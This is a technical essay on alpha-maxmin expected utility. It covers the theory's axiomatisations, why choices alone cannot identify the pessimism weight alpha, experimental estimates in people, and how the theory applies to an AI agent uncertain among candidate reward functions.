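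Uncertainty aversion is the axiom that pushes alpha to 1, as convexity does in Milnor's theorem. The lowest expected value of a mixture of two policies is at least the average of their lowest values, and equals it only if one credence is worst for both. Likewise, the mixture's highest expected value is at most the average of their highest values. A hedge can therefore raise the lowest value and reduce the highest, and alpha determines which change matters more. For example, if every credence is admissible, a coin toss between Bold and (0, 40, 100) guarantees 50. This raises the lowest value by 50 and reduces the highest by 50, so the agent prefers the hedge only if alpha is above 0.5.

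Other hedges lower the best-case expected reward without raising the worst-case one, so they lower the score at any alpha below 1, as the mixture of (0, 0, 100) and (0, 100, 0) did earlier. An axiom system for alpha-MEU has to permit this, so it can't include the uncertainty aversion axiom unmodified. Some agents with an alpha below 1 still satisfy that axiom, but their choices are also consistent with an alpha of 1 and a smaller prior set.

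### One alpha for every policy

It is easy to drop uncertainty aversion but hard to find conditions strong enough to replace it. Hartmann and Baccelli, building on a 2017 result by Zhang and Levin, explain that under standard background assumptions, if an agent always ranks a policy between its worst value and its best, its score for the policy can be written as a Hurwicz score, but with a weight that may vary from policy to policy. Even the equal-weight average has this form. It gives Bold a score of 53.3, as if alpha were 0.47, and Moderate 50, as if alpha were 0.5. So the substantive claim in alpha-MEU is that one alpha applies to every policy, and an axiomatisation has to justify that claim.

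In *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (2002; journal version 2004), Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci dropped uncertainty aversion and kept the other five axioms. They wanted to separate the ambiguity an agent perceives from its attitude to that ambiguity, using only its preferences. They defined an agent as unambiguously preferring f to g if it would still prefer f after mixing both with any third policy, in any proportion.

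Daniel Ellsberg's urn shows how a preference can fail this test. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue. But if each bet is combined with an equal bet on yellow, they may prefer the blue combination, because yellow hedges blue but not red. Their preference for red over blue is therefore not unambiguous.

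Ghirardato and colleagues proved that a set of credences always represents the unambiguous preferences, meaning f is unambiguously better than g exactly when f has the higher expected value under every credence in the set. The agent's score for any policy then lies between the lowest and highest expected values over that set, so it has the alpha-MEU form, again with a weight that can depend on the policy. Two policies must share a weight if their expected values order the credences in the same way. To make the weight constant across all policies, they added the axiom that an agent is indifferent between two policies with the same lowest and the same highest expected value.

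When an agent has a finite list of candidates, and so finitely many states, the construction in that last step allows only an alpha of 0, an alpha of 1 or a single credence. *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU* (Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq, 2021) credits this result to Eichberger, Grant and coauthors (2011).

The method of Ghirardato and colleagues can recover a smaller set of credences than the agent uses. For example, a Hurwicz agent with an alpha of 0.6 and three candidates considers every credence over them. It scores each policy as if it had credence 0.6 in the policy's worst candidate and 0.4 in its best. The worst and best candidates depend on the policy, so there are six such as-if credences. The method recovers only those six and their weighted averages, none of which gives any candidate more than 0.6.

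Over the recovered set, Bold's expected value runs from 24 to 84 and Moderate's from 38 to 62. To reproduce the agent's actual scores of 40 and 46, the weight on the minimum has to be about 0.73 for Bold and 0.67 for Moderate, even though the agent uses the same alpha for both with its own prior set. The recovered set differs from the prior set for any finite list of more than one credence when alpha is strictly between 0 and 1. Each as-if credence is then a blend of a pessimistic and an optimistic credence, and a blend can't be a corner of the prior set.

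Later authors avoided this problem by fixing the shape of the prior set in advance. In 2015 Gul and Pesendorfer characterised alpha-MEU for an agent with precise credences about some questions and none about finer ones. The prior set contains every credence consistent with the precise ones. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.7 that the right reward is either Candidate 1 or Candidate 2, and 0.3 that it is Candidate 3, but no view on how to divide the 0.7. Its score for a policy is then 0.7 times the Hurwicz score over Candidates 1 and 2, plus 0.3 times the value under Candidate 3. With an alpha of 0.6, the scores are 53.2 for Bold, 49.6 for Moderate and 40 for Hold back.

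This structure suits candidate rewards quite well. A designer could give credences to a few distinct readings of the goal, such as "make humans happy" and "make videos of happy humans", and apply the Hurwicz rule among the variants within each reading. Adding five hundred copies of one variant would not change the result, and a well-supported reading would still count for more than a far-fetched one. The drawback is that someone must first sort the candidates into readings.

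The version by Klibanoff, Mukerji, Seo and Stanca (2022) fits reward uncertainty less well. Its states are infinite sequences of outcomes, and each credence in the prior set treats the outcomes as independent draws from the same distribution. But the right reward function is normally fixed, not drawn anew for each task.

### Mirror-image policies

Hartmann found axioms that allow any prior set, as long as alpha is not 0.5. They rely on pairs of policies that economists call complementary, meaning that a fifty-fifty mixture of the two has the same value under every candidate. For example, Moderate and its mirror image, worth (30, 50, 70), are complementary because a coin toss between them is worth 50 under every candidate.

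The mirror image is useful because a policy's floor becomes its mirror image's ceiling. If the two average 50 and one has a lowest expected value of 46, the other has a highest of 54. A little algebra then gives, for any policy f and its mirror image f′,

alpha × score(f) + (1 − alpha) × score(f′) = (2 alpha − 1) × (lowest expected value of f) + 100 × (1 − alpha).

With the prior set from the first example and an alpha of 0.6, Moderate scores 50.8 and its mirror image scores 46.8. The left side is then 49.2. Subtracting 40 leaves 9.2, which is 0.2 times the floor (the policy's lowest expected value), so the floor is 46, as in the table. Anyone who knows alpha and the agent's scores for both policies can calculate the floor without knowing the prior set.

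Hartmann calls an agent that ranks policies by these floors the original agent's "pessimistic twin". The twin has the same prior set and an alpha of 1, so Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem gives the exact conditions it must meet. Hartmann translated those conditions back into conditions on the original agent. One is a stronger form of monotonicity, which applies when alpha is above 0.5 and f is at least as good as g under every candidate. It requires that alpha times the value of f, plus 1 − alpha times the value of f's mirror image, be at least as large as the same sum for g.

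The other condition replaces uncertainty aversion. Hartmann's published article, *Strength of preference over complementary pairs axiomatizes alpha-MEU preferences* (2023), describes it as a weakening of that axiom. The agent may dislike a hedge if it likes the mirror-image hedge enough to compensate. Suppose alpha is 0.8 and every credence is admissible. The policies (0, 0, 100) and (0, 100, 0) each score 20, but a coin toss between them scores 10, a loss of 10. Their mirror images, (100, 100, 0) and (100, 0, 100), also score 20 each, but a coin toss between them is worth (100, 50, 50) and scores 60, a gain of 40. Weighting the loss by 0.8 and the gain by 0.2 gives 8 points each, so the gain exactly offsets the loss.

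As alpha approaches 0.5, the condition on hedging becomes weaker and the condition on monotonicity becomes stronger. Every alpha therefore has its own axiom system, and none implies another. At exactly 0.5 the method fails, since 2 alpha − 1 is zero and the floor disappears from the formula. The obvious versions of the axioms for that case are not enough, because with three candidates, a rule that scores every policy by its middle value satisfies them, although no prior set makes it an alpha-MEU rule. Hartmann left the 0.5 case open.

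The theorem is useful to a designer who has already settled on an alpha of 0.7 and wants to know whether the conditions for that value are reasonable. It helps less with deciding whether to build an alpha-MEU agent at all, because the axioms already contain the number that needs justifying. Hartmann mentions a version that requires the axioms to hold for some unspecified alpha, but considers it less compelling because it is hard to test.

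### Completing an uncontroversial ranking

Frick and colleagues avoid putting alpha into the axioms by starting from two rankings instead of one. They adapt a 2010 approach by Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler. The objective ranking contains only the comparisons the agent considers uncontroversial, and may leave many pairs unranked. The subjective ranking covers every pair and gives the agent's choice when it has to make one.

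Both rankings must be transitive, monotonic and continuous, and neither may treat all policies as equally good. The objective ranking must also compare any two guaranteed values, and its ranking of two policies must not change when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third policy. By a theorem of Truman Bewley's, there is then a prior set such that f is uncontroversially at least as good as g exactly when its expected value is at least as high under every credence in the set. The subjective ranking must be complete and satisfy certainty independence, but it need not satisfy uncertainty aversion.

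The remaining axiom, security-potential dominance, connects the two rankings by comparing policies with guaranteed values. Policy f is more secure than policy g if, whenever g is uncontroversially at least as good as a guaranteed value, f is too. Policy f has more potential than g if, whenever a guaranteed value is uncontroversially at least as good as f, it is also uncontroversially at least as good as g. By Bewley's theorem, f is more secure when its lowest expected value is at least as high as g's, and has more potential when its highest expected value is at least as high as g's. The axiom requires the agent to choose f over g whenever f is more secure and has more potential.

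By Theorem 1 in the paper, the two rankings meet all these conditions if and only if the objective ranking is unanimity over some set of priors and the subjective ranking is alpha-MEU over the same set, with the same alpha for every policy. Together, the rankings uniquely determine the set of priors, and also alpha unless the objective ranking is complete.

The axioms imply that the same alpha applies to every policy. If a policy's lowest expected value is m and its highest is a larger number M, subtracting m from all its values and dividing by M − m gives a policy whose lowest expected value is 0 and whose highest is 1. By security-potential dominance, all policies with this lowest and highest value have the same score, which must lie between 0 and 1 and which we call 1 − alpha. Certainty independence lets us undo the rescaling, so the original policy scores m + (M − m)(1 − alpha), which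 equals alpha × m + (1 − alpha) × M.

In the first example, with a credence of 0.2 to 0.5 in Candidate 1 and 0.1 to 0.4 in Candidate 3, Moderate and Bold are both uncontroversially better than Hold back. The choice between Moderate and Bold is controversial, because Moderate is ahead by 2 points at one extreme of the prior set and Bold is ahead by 16 at the other. Security-potential dominance doesn't decide between them either, since Moderate is more secure (46 against 44) and Bold has more potential (74 against 58), so the choice depends on alpha. If every credence were admissible, no comparison among the three policies would be uncontroversial, and all of them would depend on alpha.

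The 2010 paper used a stronger connecting axiom, caution, which requires the agent to take a guaranteed value over any policy that is not uncontroversially at least as good. A cautious agent would take a guaranteed 45 over Bold, because Bold is worth 44 under one admissible credence, even though it could be worth as much as 74. Together with the condition that the agent never contradicts its uncontroversial ranking, caution forces alpha to be 1. Security-potential dominance lets the agent also give weight to the 74.

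Security-potential dominance is still a substantial assumption. Moderate's expected value runs from 46 to 58 and its mirror image's from 42 to 54, so the agent must choose Moderate at every alpha. Yet if the credences are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the mirror image is worth 54 and Moderate 46. The axiom compares the two policies' worst cases, which arise under different credences that can't both be right. Someone who thinks policies should be compared under each credence separately, as in the uncontroversial ranking, has good reason to resist this step, and without it the argument for a single alpha fails.

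An AI agent that can sometimes consult its designers could use both rankings. It could act on uncontroversial comparisons without asking, and use alpha only when it must choose and cannot get an answer. In the example, it would discard Hold back on its own and ask about Moderate and Bold.

### Two selves

In a different justification, Xia (2020), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, describes alpha-MEU as a game between two selves. A pessimistic self picks the credence that makes a policy look worst, and an optimistic self picks the one that makes it look best. The policy's score is its expected value under a weighted average of the two credences, with weight alpha on the pessimist's choice. For Bold in the first example, an alpha of 0.6 combines the worst-case credence (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) with the best-case credence (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to give (0.32, 0.4, 0.28). Bold's expected value under that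 credence is 56, the same as its alpha-MEU score.

Xia's game is an interpretation of the formula, while *Alpha-maxmin as an aggregation of two selves* (Chateauneuf, Faro and colleagues, 2024) starts from the two selves, each with its own preferences. Consistency requirements between these preferences and the agent's own yield alpha-MEU as a weighted combination of the two selves' evaluations. This explains where the formula could come from, but it assumes more than one could observe from the agent's choices. That is less of an obstacle in an AI system, because a designer could build the two evaluators.

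Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, define an incomplete ranking in which one policy beats another only if its lowest and highest expected values are both at least as high. With the same prior set, this ranks more pairs of policies than unanimity does. For example, Moderate beats its mirror image. They prove that any complete ranking that extends this one and satisfies the usual axioms, including certainty independence, is alpha-MEU with a single alpha. Their result also allows one prior set for the lowest value and another for the highest, provided the two overlap. A designer could use this to make the agent consider a wide range of credences when looking for dangers and a narrower one when looking for opportunities.

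Like Frick and colleagues, Bardier and colleagues can leave alpha out of the axioms because they start with an incomplete ranking as well as the complete ranking that describes the agent's choices. Nobody seems to have found a general characterisation that uses only the complete ranking and does not mention alpha. Bardier and colleagues too have to fix alpha before they can recover the incomplete ranking from the complete one, because several pairs of alpha and prior set can produce exactly the same choices.

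## Why choices alone do not reveal alpha

Two agents with different alphas can agree on every choice between policies. Suppose a "narrow" agent and a "wide" agent both treat Candidates 2 and 3 as equally likely. The narrow agent gives Candidate 1 a credence between one third and two thirds and has an alpha of 1, so it scores each policy by its lowest expected value. The wide agent gives Candidate 1 a credence between one sixth and five sixths and has an alpha of 0.75. Frick and colleagues use this pair as an example. Both agents score Bold at 53.3, Moderate at 50 and Hold back at 40, and their scores match for every other policy too. An agent with an alpha of two thirds that allows Candidate 1 any credence from 0 to 1 also gives every policy the same score as these two.

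| Alpha | Credence in Candidate 1 | Bold's lowest expected value | Bold's highest expected value | Bold's score | Moderate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 53.3 | 76.7 | 53.3 | 50 |
| 3/4 | 1/6 to 5/6 | 41.7 | 88.3 | 53.3 | 50 |
| 2/3 | 0 to 1 | 30 | 100 | 53.3 | 50 |

Someone who sees only the choices can't tell extreme pessimism about a little ambiguity from milder pessimism about a lot of it. Economists call this a failure of identification, meaning that different parameter values can explain the same choices.

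### The trade between alpha and the prior set

Let m be a policy's lowest expected value over the prior set and M its highest. The alpha-MEU score, alpha × m + (1 − alpha) × M, can also take this form:

(m + M)/2 − (alpha − 1/2) × (M − m).

The agent values a policy at the midpoint of its range minus a penalty, which is the width of the range times alpha − 1/2. In the table, Bold's midpoint is 65 in every row. Its range widens down the rows (23.3, 46.7, then 70) while alpha − 1/2 shrinks (1/2, 1/4, then 1/6), so the penalty is always 11.7. The agent's choices depend on this product, not on either factor separately.

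To get the same scores from a lower alpha, then, we need a larger prior set that keeps every policy's midpoint and multiplies every policy's width by the same factor. Frick and colleagues define one. Take a prior set P and a number γ of at least 1, and let Q contain every credence of the form

γ × ν + (1 − γ) × ν′,

where ν and ν′ are any two credences in P. Because 1 − γ is zero or negative, this amounts to starting at ν and moving directly away from ν′. Economists write Q = γP + (1 − γ)P and call Q the γ-expansion of P.

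A policy's expected value over Q is lowest when ν is the credence in P under which it does worst and ν′ the one under which it does best. That gives γm − (γ − 1)M, which is (γ − 1)(M − m) below m. By the same reasoning, the highest value over Q is (γ − 1)(M − m) above M. The range grows equally at both ends, so the midpoint stays where it was and the width becomes 2γ − 1 times as large. If an agent with prior set P has the weight α2, an agent with prior set Q and a lower weight α1 gives the same scores when

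(α1 − 1/2) × (2γ − 1) = α2 − 1/2, or γ = (α1 + α2 − 1) / (2α1 − 1).

For weights of 1 and 3/4, γ is 1.5 and every width doubles. The narrow agent's prior set has ends (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Multiplying the first by 1.5 and subtracting half of the second gives (5/6, 1/12, 1/12), one end of the wide agent's set.

Frick and colleagues also proved the converse. If two agents each have more than one credence in their prior sets and neither alpha is exactly one half, they make all the same choices only if they value outcomes on the same scale, their alphas lie on the same side of one half, and one prior set is the expansion of the other by the right γ. So such an agent's choices show whether it is more pessimistic than optimistic, and they determine its prior set once alpha is given. Alpha and the prior set trade off in the same way when alpha is below one half. An agent with an alpha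 of 0 and the narrow agent's prior set makes the same choices as one with an alpha of 1/4 and the wide agent's prior set.

The result extends work by Siniscalchi (2005), in *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors*, which uses Ellsberg's urn with green balls in place of the yellow ones. A person who applies maximin to a credence in green between 1/6 and 1/2 bets exactly like a person with an alpha of 3/4 who allows green any credence from 0 to 2/3. Any alpha from 3/4 to 1 fits the same bets with some prior set. Yet the two people seem to be in quite different states of mind. The person with an alpha of 3/4 admits every mixture that the description of the urn allows, while the maximin person has ruled out the most lopsided mixtures, though nothing in the description justifies this.

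Siniscalchi responds by looking for credences that the choices themselves identify. A credence counts as a plausible prior if, within some family of policies, the agent chooses as if it held that credence alone, and no other credence would explain those choices. All three agents in the table have the same two plausible priors. They use (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for any policy that does at least as well under Candidate 1 as it does on average under Candidates 2 and 3, and (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) for the rest. An observer can recover these priors from the agents' choices, but the priors don't determine alpha. An optimist with an alpha of 0 and the narrow agent's prior set has the same two plausible priors, but swaps the families of policies to which they apply.

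### How wide the interval of alphas can be

The prior set can be stretched only until a credence reaches zero. Hartmann proved that the alphas compatible with a given agent's choices always form a closed interval. Unless alpha is one half, the largest prior set goes with the alpha in that interval closest to one half, and at least one credence in that set assigns zero probability to a candidate or a group of candidates. In the table, the interval runs from 2/3 to 1, and at 2/3 the prior set includes a credence of 0 in Candidate 1.

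Hartmann's example has three states and a prior set centred on (3/8, 1/4, 3/8). The agent has an alpha of 3/4, and its credence in each state can differ from the centre by at most 1/8. An agent with an alpha of 1 and a maximum difference of 1/16 makes the same choices, and so does one with an alpha of 5/8 and a maximum difference of 1/4. If the states are the three candidates, all three agents score Bold at 46.25. To make the same choices with an alpha of 0.6, an agent would need a maximum difference of about 0.31, but its lowest credence in Candidate 2 would then be about −0.06, which is impossible. The choices are therefore consistent with any alpha from 5/8 (mild pessimism) to 1 (total pessimism), but not with a lower one.

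Hartmann traces the two ends of the interval to the two conditions in his axiom system. For a pessimistic agent, the strengthened monotonicity condition sets the lower end and the hedging condition sets the upper end.

When alpha is one half, the agent scores each policy at the midpoint of its range, so the penalty for a wide range vanishes. An observer who knew that alpha was one half still couldn't recover the prior set. If that set is symmetric around a central credence, the agent behaves as if it held the central credence alone. For example, an agent with an alpha of one half and the wide agent's prior set scores Bold at 65 and maximises expected value under (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Someone whose choices show no sensitivity to ambiguity may therefore perceive no ambiguity, or may perceive a great deal and weigh best and worst cases equally.

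### Two candidates and three

Under complete ignorance, the prior set contains every credence and alpha-MEU becomes the Hurwicz rule. Whether choices reveal alpha then depends on whether there are two candidate reward functions or three. With two, a Hurwicz agent with an alpha of 0.6 scores a policy at 0.6 times its worse value plus 0.4 times its better one. A maximin agent whose credence in each candidate can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 gives the same score, because its least favourable credence puts 0.6 on the candidate under which the policy does worse. In general, a Hurwicz agent with any alpha of at least one half matches a maximin agent whose credences run from 1 − alpha to alpha. If the only candidates are "make humans happy" and "make videos of happy humans", an observer of the agent's choices can't distinguish a moderate pessimist with no idea which is right from a total pessimist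 who is confident that the odds are close to even.

With three candidates, this match is no longer always possible. A Hurwicz agent with an alpha of 0.6 gives the policy (0, 0, 100) a score of 40. For a maximin agent to give it the same score, every credence in its prior set would have to assign Candidate 3 a probability of at least 0.4. The policies (0, 100, 0) and (100, 0, 0) require the same minimum for Candidates 2 and 1. Three probabilities of at least 0.4 add up to more than 1, so no such prior set exists.

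That rules out an alpha of 1, but a rival with an alpha between 0.6 and 1 needs a longer argument. Suppose that a Hurwicz agent has the weight α, with α above one half, and that a rival agent with a higher weight β and some smaller prior set makes the same choices. Hartmann's formula for the pessimistic twin gives the lowest expected value that the rival's prior set must assign to each policy. After some algebra, this floor is

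(1 − c) × (worst value) + c × (best value), where c = (β − α) / (2β − 1).

The policy (0, 0, 100) then has a floor of 100c, so every credence in the rival's set puts at least c on Candidate 3. By the same reasoning with (0, 100, 0), every credence also puts at least c on Candidate 2. The policy (0, 50, 50) must therefore be worth at least 100c under every credence in the set, but the formula gives it a floor of only 50c. Both hold only if c is 0, which means β equals α. A lower weight is also impossible, because the Hurwicz agent's prior set already contains every credence and cannot be enlarged.

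So a Hurwicz agent with three or more candidates reveals its alpha, at least to an observer who sees enough choices and knows the agent follows some version of alpha-MEU. The argument fails for two candidates because the policy halfway between (0, 100) and (100, 0) guarantees 50, and the formula also gives it a floor of 50.

The difference also has a geometric explanation. Expanding a prior set combines it with an upside-down copy of itself. All the credences over two candidates form a line segment, which looks the same upside down, so a longer segment is an expansion of a shorter one. All the credences over three candidates form a triangle, which is not an expansion of any smaller set because no shape combined with its upside-down copy makes a triangle.

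The same reasoning applies to the neo-additive case, in which the prior set is the full set shrunk towards a best guess. With three candidates, equal credences as the guess and δ at 0.5, the prior set is a smaller triangle that gives each candidate a credence of at least one sixth. This triangle isn't an expansion of any smaller set, so no higher alpha can produce the same choices. Lower alphas can, because there is room around the triangle for a larger prior set. For example, an agent with this prior set and an alpha of 0.75 makes the same choices as one with an alpha of 0.65 whose prior set includes all credences that give no candidate more than five sixths. Both agents score Bold at about 39.2.

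### What else an observer could look at

Frick and colleagues solve the problem by adding the agent's uncontroversial ranking, which covers only the comparisons that hold under every credence in its prior set. This ranking differs between the narrow and wide agents. For the narrow agent, Bold is uncontroversially better than Moderate because it leads at both ends of the prior set, by 53.3 to 50 and by 76.7 to 60. For the wide agent, the comparison is controversial because Moderate leads by 45 to 41.7 when the credence in Candidate 1 is one sixth.

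An observer doesn't need the whole uncontroversial ranking. Frick and colleagues point out that it is enough to see how it treats policies with at most two different values. Take a policy worth 100 under Candidate 1 and nothing otherwise, which both agents score at 33.3. The narrow agent considers it uncontroversially better than any guaranteed value below 33.3 and uncontroversially worse than any above 66.7. For the wide agent these limits are 16.7 and 83.3. In each case

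alpha = (upper limit − score) / (upper limit − lower limit),

which gives 1 for the narrow agent and 0.75 for the wide one. Once alpha is known, and provided that it isn't one half, the ordinary choices determine the rest of the prior set.

We can then also compare the alphas of agents with different prior sets. Suppose one policy's limits for one agent match another policy's limits for a second agent. If the first agent would give up its policy for a lower guaranteed value than the second would, the first has the higher alpha.

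It is hard to observe which comparisons a person finds uncontroversial. One suggestion is to offer people the option to revise a choice later for a small fee, which they presumably won't pay when they are confident. This seems reasonable, but people might also decline because the stakes are low, or pay because they are generally anxious, and either would distort the estimate of alpha.

Bose and Daripa (2016), in *Eliciting Ambiguous Beliefs Under α-Maxmin Preference*, use specially constructed bets instead. Their expert has a range of probabilities for a single event. If the range is 0.2 to 0.6 and the expert's alpha is 0.75, the expert bets on the event as if its probability were 0.3, and against it as if the probability that it won't happen were 0.5. These two numbers depend on three unknowns (alpha and the two ends of the range). A maximin expert with a range of 0.3 to 0.5 would bet identically.

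Their mechanism measures alpha with an artificial bet. The experimenter draws two numbers, say 0.2 and 0.8, and announces only that the chance of winning lies between them. An expert with an alpha of 0.75 values this bet like a lottery with a 0.35 chance of winning. The expert reports an alpha, and the experimenter then draws a random number β between 0 and 1. If β is no higher than the reported alpha, the expert receives a lottery with a known winning chance of β × 0.2 + (1 − β) × 0.8. Otherwise the expert receives the artificial bet. The expert does best by reporting the true alpha, because reporting too high an alpha sometimes yields a lottery worse than the bet, and reporting too low an alpha sometimes yields the bet when the lottery was better.

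Once alpha is known, the two betting numbers determine both ends of the range for the original event, unless alpha is one half, which makes the two equations the same. Bose and Daripa show that an experimenter can run both parts as a single procedure. Any randomising between the parts has to happen before the event is resolved, or the expert might use it as a hedge.

This works only if the expert takes the announced interval at face value. Suppose a maximin expert hears "between 0.2 and 0.8" but privately thinks anything outside 0.4 to 0.6 is far-fetched. The expert values the bet at 0.4, and the experimenter concludes that alpha is about 0.67 when it is actually 1. The procedure also assumes that the expert is as pessimistic about natural events as about artificial ones. *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (2019) also enlarges the set of options, but in a more abstract way. It represents attitudes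 to imprecision with a single weight of this kind, which its axioms make suitably unique.

Fixing the form of the prior set in advance is easier, because it needs no new kind of observation. If an observer knows that an agent with three candidates has a neo-additive prior set, the agent's choices determine both alpha and δ, unless it acts on a single credence. This is because expanding a triangle gives a hexagon, which is no longer neo-additive. With two candidates, knowing the form doesn't help, because expanding a line segment gives a longer one. An observer who is sure that the agent has Gul and Pesendorfer's prior set can also identify alpha. That set contains every credence that agrees with the agent's precise ones. In Ellsberg's urn, assuming it leads to the alpha of 3/4 and rules out maximin, but this result rests entirely on the assumption, since the bets fit both.

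Another shortcut is to assume that alpha is 1. Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, has people divide lottery tickets between an event and its opposite at varying odds. Someone with a single probability puts all the tickets on one side, except at the one pair of odds where the two sides are equally good. A maximin chooser divides them whenever the odds fall inside their range of probabilities, so the range can be inferred from the odds at which they divide the tickets. Schmidt notes that alpha-maxmin does not allow the range to be separated from alpha in this way. Bose and Daripa's expert, with a range of 0.2 to 0.6 and an alpha of 0.75, would divide the tickets only at odds corresponding to 0.3 to 0.5, and the method would yield that smaller range.

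In a small laboratory experiment, Schmidt's participants perceived almost as much ambiguity about the German stock exchange, and about another player's behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma, as about an Ellsberg urn. This comparison is more robust than the ranges themselves, because if a participant has the same alpha above one half for every event, the method shrinks each range by the same factor and the ratios between them stay correct.

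### Setting alpha and inferring it

A designer who builds an alpha-MEU agent chooses both alpha and the prior set, and so has nothing to infer. But the result means that alpha alone is a poor guide to how the agent will behave. An agent with an alpha of 1 and another with an alpha of 0.75 could choose the same policy every time if the second had a suitably larger prior set. A designer who wants a pessimistic agent to be more cautious can raise its alpha or expand its prior set, and for choices from a fixed menu it makes no difference which.

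The choice between equivalent settings can affect what else the agent does. Suppose an agent acts alone on uncontroversial comparisons and consults its designers on the others. It would choose Bold over Moderate on its own if it had the narrow agent's prior set, but would consult them first if it had the wide agent's. Agents with equivalent settings can also start to choose differently after each uses Bayes' rule to update every credence in its prior set on new evidence. If a designer has a reason for a particular prior set, such as limits that come from the evidence about the candidates, it makes sense to settle the set first and then choose alpha for it.

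An AI agent that learns how cautious to be by watching a person is in a harder position. If the person's choices match the table at the start of this section, they fit any alpha from 2/3 to 1. The agent can use any of the matching pairs to predict the person's further choices in the same setting. But if it applies the alpha to a problem of its own, the choice of pair matters. With three candidates and complete ignorance, an alpha of 1 selects Hold back and an alpha of 2/3 selects Moderate. The person's choices fit both alphas, and observing more choices of the same kind would not help. The agent would have to find out which comparisons the person considered uncontroversial, offer bets with announced limits, or keep the whole interval and treat its own choice between Hold back and Moderate as open.

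### Estimates from people

The best-known individual estimates come from *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2014), in which 154 students and staff at Berkeley each made 50 decisions. Each time, they divided a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay out. One account had a known one-third chance of paying out, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in unknown proportions. Prices varied at random, and subjects could avoid ambiguity by putting equal amounts in the two uncertain accounts. Some subjects did this far more often than they equalised any other pair, which suggests they were averse to ambiguity and not just to risk.

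For 64.3% of the subjects, Ahn and colleagues could not reject ordinary expected utility with a single probability distribution. They classified about 10% as averse to ambiguity and under 3% as seeking it. Almost a quarter over- or underweighted low payoffs in a way unrelated to ambiguity. Fifty choices may be too few to detect a weak attitude, so the 64.3% probably includes some people mildly sensitive to ambiguity.

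In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 154 subjects without assuming a particular curve for how people value money. For each alpha, they calculated how far they would have to shrink a subject's budgets before the choices became consistent with the alpha-maxmin formula. The less shrinking an alpha requires, the better it fits. On average, the fit was best for an alpha just above one half and worst near 0 and 1. Few subjects had a best-fitting alpha below 0.45, and nearly all had one below 0.65. Where several alphas fitted equally well, they recorded the one closest to one half, which pulls the distribution towards the middle.

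The formula also explained only 66 of the subjects better than probabilistic sophistication, a more flexible single-probability model that need not follow expected utility. Probabilistic sophistication did better for 69, and the two models tied for the other 19.

The estimate of about 0.55 depends on taking the prior set to be every possible division of the two-thirds probability between the uncertain accounts, so it isn't enough to show that people are nearly neutral or to set an AI agent's alpha. Dembo and colleagues point out that their data can't separate alpha from the prior set. A subject whose best-fitting alpha is 0.55 makes the same choices as a maximin subject who thinks that each uncertain account has a chance of between 0.30 and 0.37. The poor fit at an alpha of 1 is therefore evidence against total pessimism only if subjects consider every division possible. They could instead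 be totally pessimistic and think that the two accounts are about equally likely.

Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models*, estimated both parameters in a representative US sample. For gains, people tended to avoid ambiguity when the event was moderately or very likely and to seek it when the event was unlikely. Alpha-maxmin explained choices about gains best, with a constant alpha and prior sets that were lopsided for unlikely and very likely events. Dimmock and colleagues rejected both maximin and its optimistic counterpart.

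A neo-additive prior set shows how a constant alpha can produce both behaviours. If the agent's best guess gives an event probability π, the agent acts as if the probability were (1 − δ) × π + δ × (1 − alpha). With δ at 0.4 and alpha at 0.6, a guess of 0.1 becomes 0.22, a guess of 0.5 becomes 0.46 and a guess of 0.9 becomes 0.70. This makes the agent keen to bet on the unlikely event and reluctant to bet on the other two. An observer who knows the guesses can also recover both parameters, because plotting the as-if probabilities against π gives a line with slope 1 − δ and intercept δ × (1 − alpha), which is 0.16 here.

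Inferring alpha from these bets depends on knowing the agent's best guess and the form of its prior set. Taken alone, the bets on and against the unlikely event also fit a maximin agent whose probabilities for that event range from 0.22 to 0.30. That range looks wrong because it leaves out 0.1, the best guess the observer assumed.

Dimmock and colleagues also estimated higher alpha and higher perceived ambiguity for men and for people with a college education. People who were more averse to risk had higher alpha but not higher perceived ambiguity. People who avoided ambiguity about gains tended to seek it out for losses. An AI agent that learned a person's alpha only from choices about gains would probably be too pessimistic if it applied that alpha to losses on the person's behalf.

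## The scale of the rewards and the admission of candidates

In the experiments on people, every payoff was an amount of money, so a subject's best and worst cases were in the same unit. Candidate rewards have no common unit unless someone supplies one. In the running example, a score of 40 means the same under all three candidates only by assumption.

Halving every value under Candidate 1 doesn't change its ranking of the policies, with Bold still best and Hold back worst. But the value profiles become (20, 40, 40) for Hold back, (35, 50, 30) for Moderate and (50, 60, 0) for Bold, and the Hurwicz scores become 40 − 20 alpha, 50 − 20 alpha and 60 − 60 alpha. The agent now never chooses Hold back, which scores 10 points less than Moderate at every alpha, and it chooses Bold only when alpha is below 0.25 instead of 0.5. If Candidate 1's values are doubled instead, the agent chooses Bold up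 to an alpha of 0.67 and Hold back only above 0.86. An alpha of 0.6 therefore selects Moderate when Candidate 1 is halved and Bold when it is doubled, though each candidate's ranking of the policies is the same in both cases.

### Units and zero points

Evidence about behaviour can't determine the scale of a candidate reward function. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of three changes: multiplying by a positive number, moving reward between the possible next states without changing the expected amount, and potential shaping, which adds a correction built from a function of the state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that potential shaping shifts the value of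 every policy by the same amount. So replacing each of a candidate's values v with a × v + b, for any positive a and any b, doesn't change how it ranks policies.

An agent that averages over candidates has to settle each candidate's scale a but can ignore its added constant b. The Hurwicz rule needs both, since a uniform bonus under one candidate can change the agent's choice. With three candidates, one of them serving as the reference, averaging requires two numbers besides the credences, and the Hurwicz rule requires four.

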